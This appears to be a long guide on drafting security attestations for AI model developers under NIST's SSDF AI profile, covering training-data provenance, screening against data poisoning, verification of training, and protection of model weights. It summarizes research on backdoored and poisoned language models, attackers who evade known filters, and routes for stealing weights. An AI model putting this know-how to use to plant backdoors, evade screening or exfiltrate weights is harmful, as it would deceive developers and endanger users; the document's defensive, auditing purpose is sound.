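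The last sentence prevents the misreading, though it may look like a legal disclaimer. If the developer did test for backdoors, it can describe the test there instead, without promising anything about the result. Malware hidden in a file and a backdoor learned in training are different problems, and an addendum should never use the word "scan" to cover both.

### SSDF version 1.2 and the numbering problem

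The profile supplements version 1.1 of the SSDF, not the December 2025 draft of version 1.2. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026, according to *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment*. NIST wrote the draft under Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, which called for updated practices and examples for developing and delivering software securely and reliably. The draft was still not final in April, so anyone drafting an attestation should check NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page before citing either version.

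The draft's new practice on continuous improvement, PO.6, has three tasks, on development environments, tools for avoiding errors, and the handling of vulnerabilities. The new practice on updates, PS.4, is more relevant to models. It has four tasks: test every release, roll updates out in stages, keep a reliable way to return to the previous version, and maintain dependable systems for delivering updates. Booth and colleagues also prefer that customers control when they receive an update. They had ordinary software in mind, but these tasks suit a model that a developer serves online, because the developer can replace the weights without the customer installing anything. An agency could already ask the developer to attest that it tried each new version on a small share of traffic first and kept the old weights ready to restore.

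The draft otherwise adds nothing specific to AI models. Its practice on protecting code still covers only code, although the AI profile extended that practice to data. The draft includes none of the profile's six new tasks and does not cite the profile. In spring 2026, NIST's publication page showed no later revision of the profile. If NIST finalizes version 1.2 before revising the profile, the profile will supplement an outdated edition of the SSDF.

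A more immediate problem is that the SSDF and the AI profile use some of the same numbers for different things. In the SSDF, PW.3 once covered checking other companies' software. NIST moved its tasks elsewhere in 2021 and retired the numbers. The draft of version 1.2 still lists PW.3.1 as "Moved to PO.1.3", a task about telling suppliers what security the company requires. The AI profile reused PW.3 for training data. An officer who attests that the company "performs PW.3.1" could therefore mean that it screens its training data for poisoning, while a reader who has only the SSDF could think it means that the company sends its security requirements to suppliers.

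Some tasks also share a number but differ slightly between the SSDF and the AI profile. PW.2.1 concerns reviewing a software design against its security requirements. Under the SSDF, a qualified person, an automated process or both can do the review, but the AI profile calls for both. A company that relies on human reviewers alone could meet the SSDF's version and fail the profile's. The addendum should therefore give the document and its date beside every task number, as in "SP 800-218A (July 2024), PW.2.1", and write out the task.

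### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is also working on a set of overlays that could eventually make a better basis for an attestation than the profile. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalog of security controls that federal agencies already use to assess their systems, and adapts them to one kind of system. An overlay for model developers would give an assessor something much closer to a list of requirements than the profile does.

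No such overlay exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated on 20 October 2026, offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline concerns predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast rather than generate text. NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for people who adapt and use large language models and one on security controls for developers. It plans to draw on the AI profile in writing them, so an attestation based on the profile's tasks should carry over fairly well. But NIST has given no date for the developer overlay, and an agency buying a model this year can't wait for it.

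NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued. This creates a small drafting problem, because an agency's new addendum would refer to SI models while citing a profile about AI models. A one-line definition equating the two terms would prevent confusion and reassure an officer attesting to the company's access controls that they are not also declaring its chatbot superintelligent.

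## Stating where the training data came from

Three tasks in the AI profile deal with where training data came from, and a developer could truthfully attest to all three without telling a buyer anything about its data. Under PW.3.2, the main one, the developer tracks the provenance of its data, but only "when known", and documents which data has no known provenance. PS.1.2 covers protecting that data. Under PS.3.2, the developer collects, safeguards, maintains and shares provenance data for every component of a release.

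Booth and colleagues only advise developers to "consider disclosing" the provenance of training data, although "shares" sounds like a promise to the buyer. "When known" is also lenient, because a developer that kept poor records knows little about provenance and so has little to track. The second half of PW.3.2 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to list the data whose provenance is unknown, so a drafter should never drop it.

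### Keeping the record

A developer has to build the record while it assembles the corpus, because much of the information is hard to recover later. There are four steps:

1. List the sources. For each one, a manifest states how the developer got the data, from whom, when, in which version and under what license. "Common Crawl" is not a sufficient entry, because that public archive of web pages comes in dated versions with different contents.
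2. Hash the data. The developer splits the corpus into files, usually called shards, and enters a hash for each in the manifest. It can then hash the hashes together in pairs, and repeat this until one top hash represents the whole corpus. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. A change to one character in one shard changes the top hash, and the developer can later prove that a given shard belongs to the corpus without revealing the others.
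3. Log every transformation. Developers discard duplicates, spam and much else before training. For each step, the log gives the program and its version, the hashes of the input and output, and how much text the step removed. Without the log, the manifest describes the text the developer collected, which may differ a good deal from the text the model saw.
4. List what has no known origin. The entry gives the amount, where the developer found the files, and what it did to trace them.

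The hashes also make PS.1.2 much easier to attest to. If the developer recomputes them just before training and they match the manifest, nobody has altered the data since the developer made the manifest.

Later checks depend on the developer keeping the data, because a hash is useless without data to compare it with. Booth and colleagues list storage only as a consideration (PS.1.2.C1). An addendum should commit the developer to storing the data for a fixed number of years, except where a license or privacy law requires deletion. Old training data can also help the developer find the cause of a flaw.

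### Why "provenance is tracked" can mean 95% or 25%

Suppose Example Corp trains a model on this corpus:

| Part of the corpus | Share | Recorded location | Identified supplier or maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with recorded addresses | 70% | Yes | No |
| Licensed text | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Text generated in-house | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown origin | 5% | No | No |
| **Total** | **100%** | **95%** | **25%** |

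If an officer signs "Example Corp tracks the provenance of its training data", the statement is true of 95% of the corpus if provenance means a recorded location, but only 25% if it means an identified supplier or maker. Both are ordinary uses of the word. A recorded location is enough for someone who wants to know whether the developer copied a particular website. It is much less useful to an official who worries that someone planted text in the corpus, because strangers can write on many websites and a page's owner can change.

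The percentages also need a unit that shows whether repeats are counted, because developers often train on their best text several times. If Example Corp trains on the licensed text three times and everything else once, licensed text makes up 45 parts in 130 of the text processed in training. The share with an identified supplier or maker then rises from 25% to 42%, although the corpus is the same.

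The best solution is probably to leave out the word "provenance" and describe each part:

> "Annex D is the manifest of the corpus Example Corp used to pretrain Example-2 between 1 March and 30 June 2026. Of the tokens left after filtering, counting each text once, 70% are web text for which Example Corp recorded the address and collection date but not the author. Another 15% come from the licensors named in the annex, and Example Corp generated 10% with the models named there. Example Corp does not know the origin of the remaining 5%."

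(Tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure text.) A reviewer with access to the manifest could find any of these figures wrong.

### Text written by other models

Example Corp knows what produced the 10% of the data it generated, but this tells a buyer fairly little if a language model wrote it. Developers often have one model write exercises, worked solutions or sample conversations and then train another model on them. Example Corp can say which model wrote the text and when, but if that model came from another company, it usually can't say what data the model was trained on. Under a strict reading that traces provenance to whoever wrote the original material, at most the licensed 15% would qualify, and some licensors may have scraped their text from the web.

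The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is a form for developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU. Developers name any model on the market that they used to generate training data. For other models they used, they describe those models' training data "if known". This is a sensible approach, and an attestation could follow it and add the generating model's version, the date, and any documents the developer gave it to work from. Developers should be able to answer "not known" about the generating model's training data. Naming the model is still worthwhile, partly because a model can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text it generates.

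The addendum should also define what counts as generated. The Commission's section on synthetic data excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich existing data. If Example Corp had a model rewrite half of its web pages before training, it might call this cleaning and still report 70% web text. Another developer might report 35% web text and 45% generated text for the same corpus. Language models will also have written some of the untouched web pages, which can't be identified from their recorded addresses.

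### What a checker can establish afterwards

The easiest protection against a false manifest is a commitment made before training. The developer gives the top hash to the agency or a third party, who files it with the date. Anyone can then check whether a manifest produced later is the original. This prevents the developer from rewriting the record after something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the developer trained on the listed data, or on nothing else. For a model that has already been trained, a hash shows only what the developer held when computing it, so the attestation should include that date.

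A checker can re-run part of the training to test whether the stated data produced the weights. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run. The checker starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, so the checker has to set a tolerance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two ideas that reduce the need to re-run training. First, the developer computes a random seed from the hashes of all the data, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find a second, more respectable dataset that fits the same run. Second, a model briefly does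 better on text it has just seen, so a checker can test whether each checkpoint had just been trained on the data claimed for it.

Choi and colleagues tried their tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models of up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any re-running. A checker can't test for text it doesn't know about, so only re-running exposes secret additions, and a modest addition in a few places would probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues say that their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because nobody knows that data in advance.

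The system in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) is better at detecting added data. It writes a signed record of every training step, with fingerprints of the weights and the data, and replays about 1% of the steps at random. Replays alone would miss a single dishonest step 99% of the time, but the chance of missing all of 500 dishonest steps is below 1%. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the system caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Someone with full access to the training data can check whether the developer used or left out a particular text. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

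The main weakness is that the recording software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge or alter its behavior. That assumption seems reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but it is a lot to assume about a large company with a strong reason to cheat.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this assumption. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret inputs. But proving training this way is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model scores on texts that an auditor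 picks after the developer has committed to the weights. This can support a claim about the model's performance, but not about where its training data came from.

Proofs are closer to practical for fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single training steps on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used one training example and took 2 to 4 minutes to prove, plus 3 to 9 minutes of cryptographic preparation. Checking the proof took under 4 seconds. On the slowest model, 1,000 examples would take about nine days on one chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving alone takes roughly 1,000 times as long as the ordinary training step.

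*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design closest to what an attestation needs. Its proof ties the fine-tuned weights to a manifest of sources, preprocessing, licenses and quotas for each kind of data. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues note that they give no model size, so it is hard to say whether their system is really faster.

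| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training compute, plus re-running | Misses small additions |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Relies on software the developer could attack |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | About 5 to 13 minutes per example | Too slow for large datasets |
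| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported, fine-tuning only | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Unknown scale |

Leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, so an agency can't reasonably demand such a proof for a base model today. It could ask for one when a contractor fine-tunes a mid-sized model on a few hundred of the agency's own records. For new base models, a developer can deposit a hash before training with almost no effort, and one that keeps its checkpoints can let a reviewer re-run a few segments of the training.

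Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer trained the model on particular files. It would not show whether the license listed for a file is genuine, so someone has to contact the licensor to check. For web text, a reviewer can compare a sample with a public archive from the same date.

### What developers disclose now

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content using the European Commission's template. Unlike the documentation form in the EU's code of practice, the summary is mandatory and public. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

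The template requires less detail than its name suggests. Developers give the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only answer yes or no and tick the kinds of content. They don't have to give the proportions, so even if Example Corp completed the form correctly, a reader couldn't work out the 95% or the 25%. The EU's AI Office may check whether a developer filled in the form properly, but it does not check whether the developer used a particular work.

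Many developers don't do even this. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing survey by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had listed 80 summaries by early December 2026. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none. The best grades went mostly to small developers of fully open models, such as the French company Pleias. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google did slightly better.

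Developers often omit basic information. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most developers named Common Crawl without the version, and that none listed the websites they had crawled, although the template requires it. Some of the wording would fail as an attestation. Microsoft, for example, states that it "may use" a certain measure to filter illegal content. AIAL is mainly concerned with copyright holders and others whose rights are at stake, but a security reviewer would need the same missing facts.

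The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission's first demands covered copyright as well as security. Because enforcement has begun, the summaries may improve. For now, an agency could ask for the published summary as an attachment and use the addendum to request the proportions, the dataset versions and the list of unknown data.

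### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers have understandable reasons to say so little. How a company mixes and filters its sources affects how good its model is, and competitors would like to know both the mix and the filtering methods. The Commission accepted this argument when it left the exact mix out of the template. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license web data to AI companies, also expected commercial concerns to make developers hesitant to hand over training records.

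Fear of lawsuits is at least as strong. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, and AIAL found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped. A detailed public list of sources would make such cases easier to bring. A list held by an agency is safer, but someone could request it under freedom of information law, and the agency would have to show that an exemption applies.

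A sealed commitment addresses the first concern well. The developer deposits only the top hash, which reveals nothing about the sources, and keeps the manifest. If a dispute arises, a reviewer trusted by both sides can visit the developer's premises and check the manifest and data against the hash. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the developer discloses only hashes and supplies the actual data and weights on a secure cluster. The developer should not publish the hash of each document, because anyone with an identical copy could then confirm that the document is in the corpus.

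The answer to the second concern is weaker. A court can order a company to produce a manifest, and the deposited hash would make it hard to deny that the manifest is authentic, so a developer with something to hide has a reason not to make one. Buyers can probably tolerate this, since they learn something from a refusal, but the developers with the most doubtful data will be the least likely to sign.

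A sealed commitment is also worth little if nobody has the right to open it. The addendum should name the conditions in advance:

> "On 20 February 2026, before pretraining began, Example Corp deposited the top hash of the manifest in annex D with the contracting officer. Example Corp will keep the manifest and the corpus until 31 December 2031. Within 30 days of a written request, it will let a reviewer acceptable to both parties compare them with the hash."

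## Stating what was done against poisoned data

A developer can know where every file in its corpus came from and still train on text that a stranger planted to change the model's behavior. The AI profile addresses this in two tasks, PW.3.1 on checking data for poisoning before use and PW.3.3 on adversarial samples.

PW.3.1 is easy to satisfy because the developer only has to mitigate the risks it finds "as necessary". Booth and colleagues list methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, but they let the developer choose among them and don't set a minimum for how much poison to catch. A developer that ran only a spam filter could probably sign the attestation. A buyer learns more if the developer plants poisoned test samples in a copy of its data, counts how many its screening catches, and attests to the result. The developer still can't attest that the data is clean,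 because it can't count the real poison it missed.

### How little poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

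The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

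The figure of 250 has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior of little use to most attackers. The pretraining experiments mainly tested base models, and when the team fine-tuned some of them, the backdoors did not survive. Further training on clean data also weakened the language-switching backdoor, though slowly.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, in which a trigger in the prompt makes an agent issue the attacker's command. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus (roughly 500,000 documents), the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts that contained the more effective of two triggers.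 The smallest agent did so on 13%. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So making a model take a harmful action may require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, but later training on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor.

It is unclear how these results extend to leading commercial models, which are much larger. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for a planted preference for one company over another. After fine-tuning, models with around a billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% for the smallest models. Perhaps clean fine-tuning erases a mild preference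 more easily than a fixed response to a trigger.

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data may need to add only a few poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), 10 were enough to make models insert a chosen name or other detail into their answers on one kind of task. The strongest version of the attack succeeded 58% of the time, averaged over 12 models. Larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

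### Where poison enters, and the defenses at each point

Anyone can put text on the web, so the crawl is the hardest source to control. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through a real data pipeline. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages containing them. About 0.13% of attempts on random pages would therefore succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300.

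The filters kept 5.5% of the planted pages and 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they were discarding most pages, poisoned or not. A developer could truthfully report that its pipeline removes 94% of planted pages, and the buyer would badly overestimate how well it detects poison. An attestation that reports a detection rate therefore also needs to report the removal rate for ordinary documents.

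Deduplication had no effect in this test, probably because the poisoned pages were otherwise different from one another. Quality filters can pass poisoned text more often than ordinary text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined text from Poison Fountain, a project that offers corrupted text to AI crawlers. The text was wrong but better written than most of the web, and one quality classifier scored 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

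Controlling sources seems more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. The developer needs good provenance records to do this, and these measures won't help if the attacker owns the website.

Purchased and donated datasets come from fewer people, so the developer can find out who made them and hold a supplier to a contract. A matching hash confirms that the developer received the file the supplier sent, but the supplier may have collected the data carelessly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied poison in training data that third parties offer for improving benchmark scores. The researchers tested a common kind of anomaly detection, which flags text that a language model predicts poorly.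 Set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset, which is worse than flagging examples at random. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text, so a filter for unusually predictable text might have done much better, but the developer would have had to know to use one.

Outside contractors often write fine-tuning examples or rate a model's answers. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate them, though few researchers have studied how feasible that is. Sensible precautions are to verify contractors' identities, have several people rate the same answer, and cap how much any one person contributes. The cap offers limited protection if 10 examples can be enough to poison the model.

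Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 good ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most setups found none of the poison, and the best one missed most of it. One person could read all 5,140 examples in about two weeks at a minute each, but this helps only if the poison looks wrong to the reader. Developers can also have a language model rewrite every example before training. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), this improved safety against backdoors by an average of 59% and made the whole process take 38.5% longer.

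A developer can also train one model with the suspect data and one without, then compare them. Benchmark scores are a poor basis for comparison. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%. Comparing weights may work better. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a statistic computed from the weights flagged every backdoored model. At first it also flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a lower learning rate, but a correction removed these false alarms. The method needs clean models for reference, so the developer must already have data it trusts. Finding backdoors in a finished model without such a reference is harder.

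The comparison should use the full training mixture, because a suspect dataset can look harmless when tested on its own. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from another model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, a particular user name.

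### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. The filter removes 225 poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also flags about a million clean documents, so only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned.

Reviewing every document the filter flagged, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The developer would do better to delete them all, since they make up only 0.1% of the corpus. But it will then probably never know whether any of them were actually poisoned, so it should not attest to how many attacks it stopped.

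The remaining 25 documents are well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so this filter would probably defeat an attacker who planted 250. An attacker who expects the filter will plant more. If 250 documents have to survive, the attacker must plant 250 divided by the share that the filter misses:

| Share of poison the filter catches | Left if the attacker plants 250 | Needed for 250 to survive |
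|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 250 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

The filter therefore means an attack must be ten times as large, but doesn't rule it out. How much that matters depends on where the poison enters. On the web, the larger attack may still be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an older result that put the cost of poisoning 0.01% of a large public image dataset at about $60, so a tenfold increase would bring it to $600. But a contractor who writes 300 fine-tuning examples a month can't easily submit 3,000.

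### Attackers who know the filter

The table applies only if the filter catches the attacker's documents as often as it caught the test samples. An attacker who can run the same filter can discard whatever it flags and plant the rest, which lowers the filter's detection rate to nearly zero. This is a realistic worry because many developers use public filtering tools.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a case much like this on fine-tuning data. They generated short answers to ordinary questions from a model that secretly favored a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A second model, the judge, removed every answer in which it detected the bias. The researchers then used the same judge as the defender's filter and told it exactly how the attack worked. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target, and flagged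 clean data at a similar rate.

A less informed version of the judge detected 100% of the poisoned examples in a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. A developer that tested its filter only on that dataset could truthfully attest to perfect detection.

None of the eleven defenses in the study reliably stopped the attack. Rewriting every answer weakened it, reducing how often GPT-4.1 trained on the pro-Reagan data named Reagan as its favorite from 80% of answers to 60%. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number, and most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, so it would suit a dishonest data supplier much better than someone posting on websites. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

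The outlook for pretraining data is not much better. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose with no odd strings to search for, and they conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. One of the more encouraging results is for data that pairs images with text. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for patterns shared across a whole dataset, and it suppressed a wide range of attacks without being given the amount of poison. The paper still lists adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defense, as an important limit.

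The attestation should put the exact filter settings in a confidential annex, since publishing them would help an attacker. The developer should also have people who know the filter write some of the test samples to try to evade it, and should report the detection rate for those samples separately.

### What an officer can sign

This statement is defensible:

> "Between 2 and 13 February 2026, Example Corp added 2,000 test documents to a copy of the unscreened corpus for Example-2 and ran version 6 of its screening pipeline on the copy. The pipeline removed 900 of the 1,000 test documents modeled on published attacks, 240 of the 1,000 that a separate team wrote to evade it, and 0.1% of all other documents. Example Corp used the same version and settings to screen the corpus in annex D."

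This one is not:

> "Example Corp has screened the training data for Example-2 and confirms that it contains no poisoned data."

A single planted document would make the second statement false, and the officer cannot find out whether there is one. "Our screening removes 90% of poisoned data" is a more tempting mistake, because the 90% applies only to documents like the first thousand test samples. To get the same number through the screening, an attacker has to plant ten times as many documents of that kind, but only about 1.3 times as many documents like the second thousand. An officer can attest to both multiples by specifying which kind of document each one covers.

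The developer should hold the following evidence and be able to show it to a reviewer:

- the test documents, their hashes, and a note of who wrote them and what they knew about the filter
- the pipeline's code and settings
- the logs of both runs, with results for each type of attack
- a check of the test documents' hashes against the training corpus, to confirm that none of them ended up in it
- what human reviewers found in a random sample of the flagged documents

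Testing on more documents also gives a more precise estimate of a filter's catch rate. If a filter catches 45 out of 50, its true catch rate on documents of that kind could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. However, a larger test does not make the samples more like a real attacker's documents.

The same approach works for fine-tuning data, but the developer should test and report on that data separately. A filter that works well on web pages may work badly on short answers, and it can take far fewer poisoned examples to do damage in fine-tuning.

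PW.3.3 needs its own statement. Training a model on adversarial samples can make it more resistant to hostile inputs, but according to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), it doesn't guarantee protection against sophisticated poisoning. A developer shouldn't offer such training as proof that it dealt with poisoned data. The developer can attest to how many adversarial samples it used, where they came from, and how the model's error rate on a separate set of such samples changed. It should also list the samples in the manifest, because a reviewer who later finds them in the corpus could easily mistake them for an attack.

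## Stating how the model weights are protected

Once training ends, the developer has the model weights as files that someone could copy or alter. An officer can truthfully attest to specific controls on those files, how many people can access them, and what happened when hired testers tried to steal them. No officer can honestly attest that the weights are safe from, say, a foreign intelligence service, although a buyer would rather know that. The closest an officer can come is to name the attackers the company designed its controls against.

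### Theft and tampering

An attacker who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. An attacker can also tamper with the developer's own copy, perhaps to add a backdoor, and customers then use the altered model. An agency that only uses the model is probably at greater risk from tampering, although a thief can also search a stolen copy for weaknesses that the agency's copy shares.

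Booth and colleagues recommend under PS.1.3 monitoring the integrity of the weights for every model, but monitoring their confidentiality "for closed models only". A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to keep them secret, but still has to make sure that nobody altered the files before release. Its attestation should cover tampering and tell users how to check their copies against a published hash or signature.

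The attestation should count the people who can read the weights separately from those who can change them, because stealing the weights requires only read access. Training and fine-tuning legitimately change the weights, so a developer can't forbid all changes. It has to record every authorized change, with the hash of the resulting weights, so that an unexplained one stands out. Reward models need the same care, because someone who alters one can change what the main model learns without touching the main model's weights. This may be why Booth and colleagues recommend storing the two models separately.

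### The controls and the records they leave

PS.1.1, PS.1.3 and PO.5.3 name most of the controls that a developer would want to attest to:

| Control | Protects against | Record it leaves | What an outside checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Both | Dated access lists | Compare the lists with staff records, and try an account that should fail |
| Indirect access only | Theft, and tampering if the interface is read-only | Logs of requests to the interface | Try to copy the weights through the interface |
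| Encryption | Mainly theft | Storage settings and logs of key use | Try to read the stored files without the key |
| Multi-party authorization | Both | Approvals with names, times and reasons | Match a sample of accesses with approvals |
| Isolated environment | Both | Network diagrams and connection rules | Try to connect from inside and outside |
| Monitoring | Both, once an attempt begins | Alerts and notes on the response | Stage a theft and see whether anyone notices |

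Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. The developer decides what the work requires, so a company that gives 500 researchers access can still claim to follow the principle. A buyer learns more from the number of people with access. RAND (2024), a research organization, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

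Under indirect access, staff can send prompts or run approved programs but can't open or copy the weight files. A limit on how fast data can leave the servers strengthens this control and gives the officer a number to attest to. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only connection out carries 1 megabyte per second. Copying the files would take at least 23 days, or about six if the thief first compressed them to a quarter of their size. At four bytes per token, the same connection could send 50 tokens a second to each of 5,000 users. A popular service has far more users at once and needs faster connections, which would also speed up a theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would harm it severely and still not work.

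An attestation that the weights are encrypted should specify whether they are encrypted in storage, while moving between machines, or while the chips are using them. Encryption in storage and in transit is routine. Encryption in use requires confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the server. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but considered it not ready for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps in commercial chips, and the makers don't claim that these chips withstand physical attacks.

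Multi-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve an action, is probably the easiest control to check, because a single access without an approval would make the claim false. A reviewer can also look at how often approvers refuse requests and how long they take to decide. If they approve every request within seconds, the control provides little protection in practice.

A developer can rarely air-gap a model, meaning fully isolate it from outside networks, if it sells the model as an online service. It can more plausibly attest to isolating the copies it uses for training or research, and should identify those copies.

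PO.5.3 calls for monitoring that raises an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. The developer sets the threshold, so having alerts proves little. The developer can learn more by placing decoy weights on its network and having testers try to copy them, much as it can plant poisoned documents to test its data screening. An officer can then attest to how many attempts the monitoring caught and how quickly.

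PS.1.3.R4 recommends "risk-proportionate" practices and lists encryption, multi-party authorization and isolated environments as examples, without requiring any of them. These examples differ greatly in strength. RAND includes encryption of stored weights among the measures for a system that stops only amateurs, and complete isolation among those for a system that might stop the most capable states.

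### RAND's five levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers that the system should probably stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, compliance with the SSDF |
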